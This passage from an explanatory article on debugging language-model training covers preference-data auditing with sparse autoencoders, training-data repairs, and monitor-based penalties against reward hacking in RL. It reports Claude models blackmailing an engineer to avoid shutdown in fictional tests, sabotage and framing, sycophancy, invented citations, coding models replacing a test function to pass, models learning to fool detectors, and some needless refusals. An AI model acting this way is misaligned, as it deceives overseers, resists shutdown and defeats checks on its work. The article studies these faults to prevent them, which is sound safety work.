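6. A language model writes 20 new training examples for each failure. For a concept gap, they contrast the concept with similar ones. For a reasoning deficit, they spell out the missing steps.

One question was about how high potassium in the blood makes cells lose their excitability. The model's answer included the effects on a heart trace but left out the inactivation of sodium channels. The label led to the concept "Sodium Inactivation" and to a statement of why the channels fail to reset. After training on new examples about this, the model answered correctly.

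In the experiments, one round of repair raised the average score of all nine models, by between 0.77 and 32.67 percentage points. This is weaker evidence for the tracing than it seems, because the new examples came from the failed questions and the same test measured the improvement. Better evidence comes from parts of MMLU, a general knowledge test that the repairs didn't draw on, where all nine models improved by only 0.3 to 1.8 points. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the repaired models started again from the base model or continued from the first fine-tuned version. If they continued, extra training could explain some of the gain.

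The classification of failures is also doubtful. The judge receives the question, the right answer and the model's answer, but none of the training data, so it can't determine whether a concept was missing there. Each training example has labels for the facts it covers, so a team can check by counting the examples that cover the fact in question. The team can also ask the model about each statement in the chain separately. If the model gets them all right and still fails the full question, "reasoning deficit" is a reasonable description.

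The paper's sample report suggests that the question format may also explain some failures, but the judge had no way to choose that explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model got 4,804 of 14,072 questions wrong, and the judge labelled 1,509 of these failures as concept gaps and 3,093 as reasoning deficits. Of the 4,804 failures, 4,787 were on questions that can have several right answers and give no credit for a partly right one. In both of the failures that the report prints, the model chose all four options when only three were correct. A model that tends to choose too many options would fail such questions even if it knew the subject fairly well. Questions of this type made up 6.8% of the original training examples and 30% of the repair examples, so the model may have improved partly through practice with the format. The paper attributes its Llama model's low first score to trouble with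 the format, and that model then gained the most.

Astronomy scores also fell for five of the nine models, which the averages don't show. In the repair round, training examples are allocated based on the number of errors in each subject. Astronomy has far fewer test questions than most subjects, and therefore fewer errors, so it probably lost much of its training data.

### Reading a preference dataset before training on it

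A preference label doesn't record why one answer was preferred, so if the better answers also happen to be more flattering, the model may learn to flatter. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) try to find such unintended lessons before preference training begins. They studied Dolci, a dataset of roughly 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for its Olmo 3 models. They mostly used a version of Llama that they had already put through SFT. The researchers work at Goodfire, which calls the method predictive data debugging and is building it into Silico, the platform it sells. Ai2 (2026) has also published an account of the work, but it relies on Goodfire's experiments and isn't an independent replication.

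The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, here about 65,000. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a table. Bhalla and colleagues then proceed as follows:

1. They run both answers in each pair through the model and record how often each feature is active.
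2. They group features that tend to be active together, which gives 814 clusters. One cluster might stand for refusing a request.
3. They sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that appear in either answer. This step ignores which answer the label prefers, because otherwise the groups would already contain the pattern they are looking for.
4. Within each group, they measure whether each feature cluster is more common in the preferred answers or the rejected ones.
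5. They keep the differences that point the same way in both halves of the data, rank them, and read examples of the largest.

For one pair of answers and one feature cluster, the score in step 4 is:

u = (features active only in the preferred answer − features active only in the rejected answer) / features in the cluster

A feature counts as active if it responds to more than 1% of the word-pieces in an answer. Take an invented cluster of ten refusal features. If one is active only in the preferred answer and seven only in the rejected answer, u is (1 − 7)/10, or −0.6. The method then compares the average inside a group of pairs with the average elsewhere:

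Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

Suppose the average is −0.30 for pairs whose request presents a crime as fiction and −0.05 for all other pairs. Then Δ is −0.25, which predicts that preference training will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average for the other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer in general, and longer answers activate more features of every kind.

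With 814 clusters and 512 groups, there are nearly 417,000 combinations, and some will look important by chance. Requiring a difference to have the same direction in both halves of the data is only a weak check, because pure noise would pass about half the time. Ranking each difference by the smaller of its results in the two halves is a better safeguard, and so is reading the examples.

A second version of the method selects the pairs whose prompts share a concept and looks for what distinguishes the preferred answers in those pairs. This can separate a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice, which an overall count of refusals can't do.

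### Checking the predictions against the trained model

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs with DPO and compared its answers before and after. Predictions across the whole dataset accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature clusters changed (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58. Many of those prompt types each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, so their effect on the model is small and hard to measure.

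An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it doesn't mean that the method predicts 90% of what a user would notice. The prompts in this check came from Dolci, so the result may not hold for very different prompts. The same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so both would miss any behaviour it doesn't represent. Goodfire's post about the research, *Predictive Data Debugging*, argues that the method works better than having a language model read the dataset, because the language model has to guess what training will teach. The check didn't test that claim, because it didn't compare the method's predictions with a language model's guesses.

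Separate tests of behaviour are more persuasive. The method predicted that Dolci would weaken refusals, and after DPO the models did comply with harmful requests more often. The tests covered Llama and Olmo models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on a different preference dataset. The models' general abilities improved at the same time, so capability benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. According to Ai2, the researchers traced part of the weakening to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. In an example from Goodfire, the user invents a world without ethics and asks an AI character to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer accepts the story, and the rejected answer refuses.

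Some of the lost refusals had been unnecessary, since the models also refused harmless requests more often before DPO, including ones that merely sounded dangerous.

The repairs only partly confirm the tracing. The most consistent repair changed the reward to favour refusals, which could restore refusals regardless of which examples had weakened them. Removing the suspected pairs and retraining tests more directly whether those pairs were responsible, but this gave less consistent results across the models.

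The flattery was harder to notice because DPO made little difference on general tests of sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. The prompt-based search found a group of pairs about speculative physics in which the preferred answers flattered the user. When the researchers wrote new prompts of that kind, the model praised the user's ideas more after DPO than before. They found few clearly sycophantic pairs elsewhere in Dolci, which would explain why scores on a general test barely changed.

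DPO also made the model better at naming the benchmark a question came from, which could make later test results harder to trust. And it made the model add more web links to its answers on sensitive subjects, apparently because the labels had rewarded answers that looked well supported. The researchers checked the links by hand and found that nearly all were invented.

The team had limited success in removing these habits. For each prompt-specific habit, Bhalla and colleagues report the best result from several changes to the data or training. Only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and the links remained more common than before DPO. The reductions in physics flattery and benchmark recognition could have been due to chance.

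The fan fiction about dying fish, mentioned earlier, shows that a correct trace can be incomplete. The researchers removed the matching stories from the preference data, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write them. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the Olmo data for SFT, the stage before DPO. Their explanation is that the model already had the tendency and that other preference pairs, perhaps ones about ordinary fan fiction, strengthened it. If so, the removed pairs were only one of several causes.

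### The planted goblins

Researchers who plant a fault themselves know its cause. With OpenAI's goblin problem in mind, Bhalla and colleagues rewrote about 5% of the SFT responses, and the preferred answers in about 5% of the preference pairs, to include the word "goblin". The rejected answers in those pairs were neutral. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to a set of test problems. Four different changes to the data or training each reduced this considerably.

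As the paper describes it, the experiment is better evidence that the method can fix a known fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The researchers built their goblin detector from specially written answers with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. In a stricter test, one team would plant an undisclosed trait and another would search for it with only the dataset and the model. The second team should also search a clean copy of the data to find out how many of its discoveries are false alarms.

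The researchers also had to plant goblins in the SFT data, because preference training can't easily strengthen a habit that the model almost never shows. More aggressive settings could have forced the model to learn the habit, but would have weakened its other abilities. The effect of a preference pair therefore depends on what the model has already learned, and the same pair could be harmless for one checkpoint and harmful for another.

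### Predicting a fault or finding it afterwards

The main advantage of prediction is that it takes less compute than a pilot run. Once the autoencoder exists, the team only has to run the dataset through the model and compare the answers. The pilots in *No Second Run* together used 4 trillion word-pieces, about a third as many as the main run, although they also served to test the training settings. For a short round of preference training on a small model, prediction saves much less compute, and it may be simpler to train the model and test it, especially if the team would otherwise have to build an autoencoder first.

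Prediction can also reveal behaviours that nobody has a test for, and because it starts from the examples, the team knows which ones to inspect. But it can only find faults that show up in the examples. It would have missed the data loader that changed the order and the hidden stop marker described in the first section, which made a model ramble on after correct answers. It also needs an existing dataset, whereas in RL the model produces much of its own training material during training. Finally, it shows what will change but not whether the change is bad, so a person has to notice that more links means more invented links.

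Testing afterwards measures what the model actually does, whatever the cause, including faults in the code and the combined effect of several training stages. But it covers only the prompts someone thought to try. By the time a failure appears, the data, settings and code may all have changed, which leaves more possible causes to rule out.

The two approaches work well together because a prediction can supply the missing test. In the physics flattery example, the researchers found a suspicious group of pairs, wrote new prompts of the same kind, and ran them on the model before and after DPO. If DPO hasn't changed the behaviour, the team can keep those pairs rather than discard useful data.

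## Turning a finding into a change in training

Suppose the team has traced the coding assistant's file deletions to training examples in which the assistant treats a vague request as permission. The team could remove those examples, rewrite them so that the assistant asks first, or leave the data alone and add an instruction to the system prompt, the text a model receives before each conversation. In a linear pipeline, the system prompt is often the only fix that can still help the current model. A team debugging during training can use any of the three, but it also has to decide which checkpoint to resume from, because deleting an example from the dataset doesn't undo its effect on the model.

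### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The main repairs suit different causes. In this table, an environment is a simulated setting, with files, tools and scoring, in which a model practises a task during RL.

| Diagnosis | Repair | Main cost | How it can misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular examples teach the failure | Remove them and go back to a checkpoint that hasn't seen them | Repeating the training since that checkpoint | Other examples teach the same habit |
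| The data don't show what to do in such cases | Add examples or rewrite existing ones | Writing and checking good answers | The model overdoes the new behaviour or copies a quirk of the examples |
| The reward favours bad answers | Correct the reward | Repeating some of the RL | The new reward has a flaw of its own |
| The model can finish a task by cheating | Close the loophole or drop the environment | Engineering time for each environment | The model finds another loophole, or loses practice at a useful skill |
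| The model behaves well only in familiar settings | Broaden the mix of environments | Building and checking more environments | The gain is small, or a new environment rewards something bad |

These diagnoses can overlap. The scorer that gave the coding assistant credit for an unchecked claim that tests had passed was both a bad reward and a loophole. Developers can also penalise the model whenever a detector flags the failure, but this creates other problems.

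### Removing data and adding data

Removing the data that teach a failure is the most direct repair, but adding better data can work better. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch to test whether text about AI affects how a model acts when told that it is an AI. Each test question offered a good and a bad course of action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad one 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the pre-training data, lowered this to 31%. Keeping all the original data and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs, which made up about 1% of the total, lowered it to 9%. The added documents had an advantage because they covered the same scenarios as the questions, but the ranking was the same on questions with no matching documents, where the three rates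 were 40%, 22% and 6%.

Each of these runs took about 20,000 processor-hours. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding documents only during the last tenth of the base model's training, so a team could try this repair without restarting training from scratch.

Adding good data without removing the bad can also hide a failure. Researchers had already found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gives malicious answers about unrelated subjects. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But the rate was 22.3% when they used a system prompt to request the answer as a piece of Python text, which made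 the question look more like the training data.

Training on good conversations after the insecure code worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the same system prompt fell to 0.41%, though that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt. GPT-4o gave no such answers if it had never trained on the insecure code. So when a team knows which batch is bad, returning to a checkpoint from before that batch is safer than diluting it. If that would take too much compute, the team should at least test the repaired model on prompts that resemble the bad batch. Most mistakes developers make are milder than training on deliberately insecure code, and may have smaller lasting effects.

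Removing data can also reveal that the diagnosis was wrong. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 3 Flash model on synthetic conversations meant to teach it good character traits. In one test, the model played a therapist whose client had delusions. The researchers suspected that it was endorsing the delusions because too many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings. After they removed those answers and retrained, the model opened that way in 20% of responses instead of 26%, but it endorsed delusions at about the same rate.

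### Side effects of new examples

Reasonable training examples can still teach a model a bad habit. Google DeepMind's researchers wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague questions, and the trained model then asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" The examples had not shown it when to refrain from asking. The coding assistant's new examples, like its regression suite, should therefore include cases where the user has already given permission.

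Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe a wider version of the problem in *Chunky Post-Training*. Developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose and style, and the model may learn to react to the style. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said no and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Something about the question had apparently triggered a habit of contradicting people. In Tülu 3, a model with public training data, Murray and colleagues often traced such failures to simple causes, like a narrow set of examples used to teach a broad idea.

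To catch these patterns before training, Google DeepMind has a language model read batches of synthetic examples and list anything that recurs, then counts how often each pattern appears in a larger sample. Its researchers also recommend mixing new examples into the ordinary SFT data. When they trained on the new examples alone, after the ordinary training, the model was much more likely to behave strangely.

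### Rewards and loopholes

A reward may need correcting even when the model is getting better at its task. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has a limited allowance and can profit by exceeding it. Training for success at the task led the model to do more useful work within its allowance, but also to commit more profitable violations. Safety training reduced the violations and kept the useful work. These results carried over to new wordings of the rules and to tasks with a separate limit for each account. When the allowance grew, the model used the extra permission, so it hadn't simply learned to do less.

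A better reward doesn't erase what the model learned from the old one, so the choice of checkpoint matters here too. OpenAI removed the goblin reward too late to keep goblins out of GPT-5.5.

If a team can't close every loophole, it can try inoculation prompting. During training, the developers add a statement to the prompt that the bad behaviour is allowed or expected, so that learning it is less likely to make the model dishonest in general. They leave the statement out when the model is in use. Dubiński and colleagues found that this reduces misbehaviour in standard tests but can create new triggers for it. After they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", a harmless prompt such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring out misaligned answers.

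The side effects were smaller when the model trained on its own answers, as it does in RL. In an experiment with deliberately false trivia answers, a model trained on its own answers gave misaligned responses 11.6% of the time when the exact inoculation prompt was repeated, compared with 21.6% for one trained on another model's answers. These experiments used SFT, so they don't show how much of the problem remains in RL. Closing the loophole is better where possible, because the model then gets no practice at exploiting it.

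### Repairs outside the weights

A team can add or remove a system prompt instruction in minutes, even when people are already using the model, and the instruction won't change the model's behaviour where that prompt isn't used. This makes it a good stopgap while the team fixes the training. But businesses that build on the model may write their own prompts, which would leave the instruction out. The cause also stays in the training data or rewards, where it can affect the next model.

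Tice and colleagues' models allow a rough comparison between using a system prompt and making a repair in training. They gave the models identical SFT and preference training, then tested them with a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The model with ordinary pre-training data still chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the one with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. The prompt reduced bad choices but didn't make up for the missing documents.

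If an instruction in the prompt corrects a model's behavior, developers can also train the model to behave that way without it. They sample answers with the instruction in place, delete the instruction, and fine-tune the model on the answers. Anthropic used this method to try to stop Claude from committing blackmail.

### Where the blackmail came from

In one of Anthropic's fictional tests, a model reads a company's email and learns that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed that person in up to 96% of trials. The Claude 4 models were the first whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, and blackmail was one of several problems it found.

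Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* begins with two hypotheses about the blackmail. Post-training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have come from the pre-trained model and post-training had not done enough to discourage it. Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, concentrating on alignment data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly and levelled off early in the run. If that training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen, so Anthropic believes the second hypothesis is largely right. The contents of the training are also consistent with it, since Claude 4's alignment data consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chat, whereas in the blackmail test the model uses tools and acts on its own.

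*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the extended version of the post, divides the first hypothesis in two. The encouragement could have come from the alignment training or from other parts of training, such as those that teach the model to do useful work. The scaled-down run is much weaker evidence against the second possibility because it concentrated on alignment data.

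Kutasov and colleagues think the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pre-training about how an AI would act. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. That fits their explanation, since alignment training had taught the model how Claude should behave. It still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

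### Training on near-copies of the test

Anthropic first tried the obvious fix, which was to train the model on good responses to scenarios resembling the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues sampled responses and kept about 10,000 in which the model declined the unethical option, totalling about 30 million tokens (word-pieces). Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on them reduced misaligned behaviour from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The gain was small, given that every example showed the right decision in almost the same situation. Selecting examples using scores from Anthropic's RL preference model worked even less well, apparently because those scores were also a poor guide to how to behave in these scenarios.

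Next, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt when the model generated its answers, then removed them before training. The best instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, acknowledge uncertainty and respect established rules. The new answers contained more deliberation about ethics and values, and training on them reduced misaligned behaviour to about 3%. Training on a larger set, of about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

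Anthropic concludes that the reasons in an answer matter more than the action. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results in a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the result. But the temporary instructions also told the model to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, so the answers may have differed in more than their reasoning. A stricter test would train one model on a set of answers and a second model on the same answers with only the ethical deliberation removed.

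### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on the near-copies might also pass the test without behaving better in general, so Anthropic looked for training data that were nothing like the test. In its "difficult advice" dataset, the user has the dilemma. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The model, which faces no threat and takes no action itself, discusses the trade-offs but leaves the choice of a threshold to the people responsible.

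Three million tokens of this advice did as well on the tests as the near-copies, with what Anthropic calls a 28-fold improvement in efficiency. That figure comes from a comparison with the larger set of near-copies:

85 million / 3 million ≈ 28

Compared with the 30-million-token set that brought the rate down to 3%, the saving is about tenfold, which is still large.

Most of the benefit depended on the last step in writing the data. Claude drafted a user's question that posed a dilemma, improved its wording, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Without that rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly below the original 22%. Without the improved wording of the question, it was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result of about 1%.

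So the advice data's difference from the test doesn't by itself explain why it was effective. The comparison with the near-copies is also hard to interpret, because Kutasov and colleagues describe the final rewriting only for the advice data. Rewriting the near-copies in the same way would show how much of the saving came from better answers and how much from the change of subject.

The results on other tests are a stronger argument for the advice data. On an older version of Anthropic's broader alignment assessment, the model trained on advice behaved better than models trained on either set of near-copies. The larger set of near-copies had made blackmail, sabotage and framing about as rare as the advice data had, so those three tests alone would not have shown the difference.

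Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the test scenarios, and the model hardly ever committed blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment.

### The constitution, stories and unused tools

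If the behaviour comes from pre-training, training on more text of the same general kind might change it. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents such as blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these documents and then on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large set that emphasised stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The rate kept falling as they added documents, up to the largest set they tried, about 350 million tokens. The starting model and the tests were different from those used for advice, so these results don't show that documents work less well than advice.

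Documents taught the model the facts in the constitution better than chats containing the same information did. The models that recalled the constitution best also tended to blackmail less often, although a model could learn to recite it without following it. When Google DeepMind tried a similar method, its early models could name the traits that the documents described but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

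In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic broadened the company's RL environments, most of which contained a harmful request in a simple chat. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts but left the user's message unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, but mixing in these environments still led to a small but significant improvement on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. This result supports the idea that the chat-based training had left a gap. Changing the environments this way also took far less work than building realistic tasks for an agent.

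### What a successful repair shows about the cause

On social media, Anthropic went further, saying it believed the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical blog post, gives two other explanations that fit the same results. The model might have been imitating stories about human blackmailers, encouraged by a plot that made the affair so convenient to use. Or RL might have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many positive stories could have overwhelmed the tendency even if the stories had nothing to do with its origin.

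Some readers fairly replied that the stories' success at least shows that pre-training has a strong influence, which makes Anthropic's explanation more plausible. A direct test, though, would be to remove the suspected text and train the model again. Tice and colleagues did this with much smaller models. They found that text about AI made bad choices more common, but about two-thirds of the bad choices remained after filtering. Such text is probably part of the cause in larger models too, though answering the study's multiple-choice questions is very different from committing blackmail as an agent.

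A team can use a repair without knowing what caused the failure, as with EvalRx's audio repair, but the cause matters for keeping the failure from returning. If capability training had encouraged the blackmail, for example, more of that training might bring it back.

### Choosing between a narrow and a general repair

A narrow repair trains the model on the situation in which it failed. A general repair is meant to change whatever produced the failure, so it should also help in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a contained problem, such as one particular jailbreak. They thought the blackmail was a warning sign of a broader problem, in which case a narrow repair would remove the sign and leave most of the problem in place.

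Before choosing a fix, the coding team can check how widely the assistant oversteps. If it does so only when deleting files, a few hundred corrected examples may be enough. If it also sends emails and changes databases without permission, the team should train it to respect permission more broadly and keep at least one of these situations out of training as a test. Anthropic's standard procedure is now similar. It tests possible causes, develops a repair using an evaluation kept out of training, and applies the repair to a large run while watching for unexpected effects.

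General repairs have worked for other developers too. Google DeepMind tried a recipe much like Anthropic's. Fine-tuning on synthetic chats improved Gemini's behaviour on all four of its safety tests, even though the chats were single questions and answers and most of the tests involved long conversations or tools. Training on documents helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's abilities. The researchers sometimes had trouble telling whether a model was refusing to use a tool for good reasons or had forgotten how to use tools. An agent that can't send email will pass a blackmail test, so a team should always test performance on ordinary tasks as well.

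In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used RL to improve a model's behavior broadly. They mixed a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction into otherwise standard RL data. The model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations than a model with the same starting point and the same amount of RL, though many of these evaluations measure related things, so the results aren't independent. A stricter test of generalization used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health.

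### Whether the repair lasts through later training

A fix made partway through training has to last through the rest of it. Kutasov and colleagues tested four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic SFT, and the other three trained first on documents about the constitution. Two of those three then trained on high-quality chats about avoiding harm or about Claude's values instead of the generic SFT data. All four then went through RL, and the versions that behaved better at the start of RL continued to do so throughout the run.

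However, this RL used environments designed to make the model less harmful, so it encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the repair. A long run of RL on maths and coding would be a harder test. Anthropic's released models go through much more varied training, and those since Opus 4.5 have avoided blackmail in these tests, but they also received many other improvements.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a harder test, using three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on reasoning tasks such as maths and coding, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still differed in the expected order,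 though by less than in Tice and colleagues' study. In more realistic chats, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar behaviour, and on agent tasks all three copies averaged about the same.

The blackmail test was a partial exception. The copy trained on good documents did better than the copy trained on bad ones, but both did better than the copy trained on neither. Training on documents about AI misbehaviour may therefore help a model avoid it, whether the AI in them ends up behaving well or badly. OpenAI also suggests that such documents may make models better at recognising tests. Anthropic's main comparison was with a model not trained on the documents, so it can't separate these effects from the effect of good examples. But Anthropic used different documents and followed them with training on how to behave, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Anthropic's repair would fade.

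Later fine-tuning can weaken a repair, even if the fine-tuning is unrelated to safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites earlier findings that safety holds up better under fine-tuning when developers introduce it during pre-training. The paper transfers this advantage to an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model by having it learn from a teacher model that received safety training from the start. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the student stayed safer than a version given only the usual safety post-training.

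Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice and found that its behaviour outside medicine worsened far less than a comparison model's. The comparison model had received no RL at all, so ordinary RL may account for some of this resistance.

Unwanted behavior learned early in training can also persist. Murray and colleagues studied failures in the final Tülu 3 model, after RL, and traced many of them to patterns in the SFT data. A team that finds a fault in an early stage shouldn't assume that later training will remove it.

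## Penalising or filtering detected failures during reinforcement learning

Closing a loophole is the better fix, but a team has to find it first, and a large RL run can contain many that nobody has noticed. A detector can catch some of the resulting failures. In a linear pipeline, a company typically runs a detector on the finished model's outputs to block bad ones. A debugging team can also run it on each rollout during RL, where its results affect the weights.

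### What happens to a flagged rollout

Most of these experiments use the kind of RL described earlier, which compares a group of answers to the same problem. Let rᵢ be the reward for answer i, and let dᵢ be 1 if the detector flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A penalty of size λ changes the reward:

new rewardᵢ = rᵢ − λdᵢ

Filtering, also called screening, leaves the rewards alone and changes the batch:

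answers used in the update = those with dᵢ = 0

Suppose a coding model gets 3.5 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that fails them. It answers one problem four times. One answer is a hack that passes, one is an honest solution, and two are wrong. The detector flags only the hack. Subtracting the group's average from each reward gives the direction in which training pushes:

| | Hack | Honest solution | Each wrong answer |
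|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Penalty of 3 | −0.75 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Filtering | No effect | +2 | −1 |

Penalising a detected hack trains the model away from it, while filtering only stops training from encouraging it. If the detector flags a legitimate solution by mistake, a penalty discourages that solution, whereas filtering just discards it. A hack the detector misses still earns its full reward under either method.

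### The first comparison on Qwen3-4B

In December 2025, researchers compared the two methods on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using medium and hard programming problems. A function called run_tests checked each solution, but a flaw in the set-up let the model replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the name but not the flaw. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and the unmonitored models ended up hacking in 79% of their answers. In another 14%, they replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

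Because the researchers knew the loophole, they could build a perfect detector. Penalising detected hacks reduced hacking to about 0%, and filtering them out reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also improved programming performance more than training without the loophole did, which surprised the researchers. They think some hacking remained with filtering because the detector didn't flag correct solutions that also replaced the tests, so training kept rewarding those solutions and the model replaced tests more often.

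They then simulated weaker detectors by randomly flipping some of the perfect detector's verdicts, and tested two realistic detectors, a probe and a judge model. They ran each version with three seeds. With penalties from a simulated detector that was 90% accurate, the average hacking rate was 15%, because one run learned the hack. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but penalties based on it prevented hacking in all three runs. Filtering with the same probe failed to prevent hacking in one run. The judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught most of the hacks but also flagged a lot of honest work. Penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection, but two of the three filtering runs learned to hack. The models also learned less about programming when either method used this judge.

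Filtering is particularly vulnerable to a poor detector. When the detector discards more than half of a batch, the few hacks it misses make up a large share of what remains, and hacking can become dominant within a few steps. At the same detector accuracy, however, filtering reduced the models' programming performance by about two percentage points less than penalties did.

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, which needs no detector. One training prompt told the model that its sole objective was to pass the evaluation tests, and another explained the loophole. Results varied widely between runs. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the hack almost completely. Combining the two prompts protected best but reduced programming performance most. The researchers didn't test whether inoculation also limited dishonesty outside programming.

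### Why the detector's accuracy was a poor guide

Three seeds is a small sample when most runs either avoid the hack or learn it thoroughly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up from November, used ten seeds for each version and added two environments. In one, the model answers patients' medical questions and can earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In the other, it writes short biographies and can score well by adding plenty of detail, much of it false.

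In the follow-up, most programming runs still learned to hack when Wong and colleagues penalised them using an ordinary probe or judge, and the resulting models were much worse programmers than those trained without the loophole. The probe's training data may partly explain why these results were less encouraging than December's. The earlier probe was trained on examples of test tampering, but the new one was trained on other kinds of data. The new runs were also twice as long.

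Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. The simulated detectors made their mistakes at random, so the model had no pattern to learn. A model can learn to pass a real detector without giving up the behaviour, so the detector's accuracy on old examples is a poor guide to how well it will work later in the run.

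Wong and colleagues compared four judge models that had scored about the same beforehand. More capable judges tended to remain more reliable during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse, so it doesn't reliably help.

### When does hacking pay?

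The expected reward helps to explain when a penalty works. Take a detector that is right 90% of the time, and a penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests. A caught hack keeps only the 0.5 for working code, and a missed one gets the full 3.5:

hack: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest attempt has a 10% chance of an undeserved penalty, whether or not the solution is correct:

correct solution: 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 3.2

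wrong solution: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2.5) = 0.2

When hacking starts to spread, the model solves about 35% of the problems, which gives:

honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.2 + 0.65 × 0.2 ≈ 1.25

Honest attempts therefore earn more reward on average, which matches how well the models did when Wong and colleagues trained them with the simulated detectors. But this advantage depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a share s of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.2 + 3s on average, which equals the average reward for a hack when s is 20%, about the model's initial success rate on the standard problems. With a 70% accurate detector, the model would have to solve 60% of the problems for honest attempts to match hacks.

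Honest attempts can earn more reward than hacks on average but less on the hardest problems. If the model never solves a particular problem, an honest attempt at it is worth 0.2 and a hack 0.8. Training compares answers to the same problem, so it will favour hacking there. A larger penalty can remove this advantage, but it also makes each false alarm more harmful.

This suggests that training on easier problems would reduce hacking, and Wong and colleagues found that it does. All the unmonitored runs on the hard set learned to hack, compared with 60% of those on an easier set, where the model initially solved 49% of the problems. Hacking also appeared about 70 steps later on average on the easier set. To check whether the easier problems had only delayed hacking, they extended those runs from 400 steps to 800 and saw little change.

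### Choosing how hard to push

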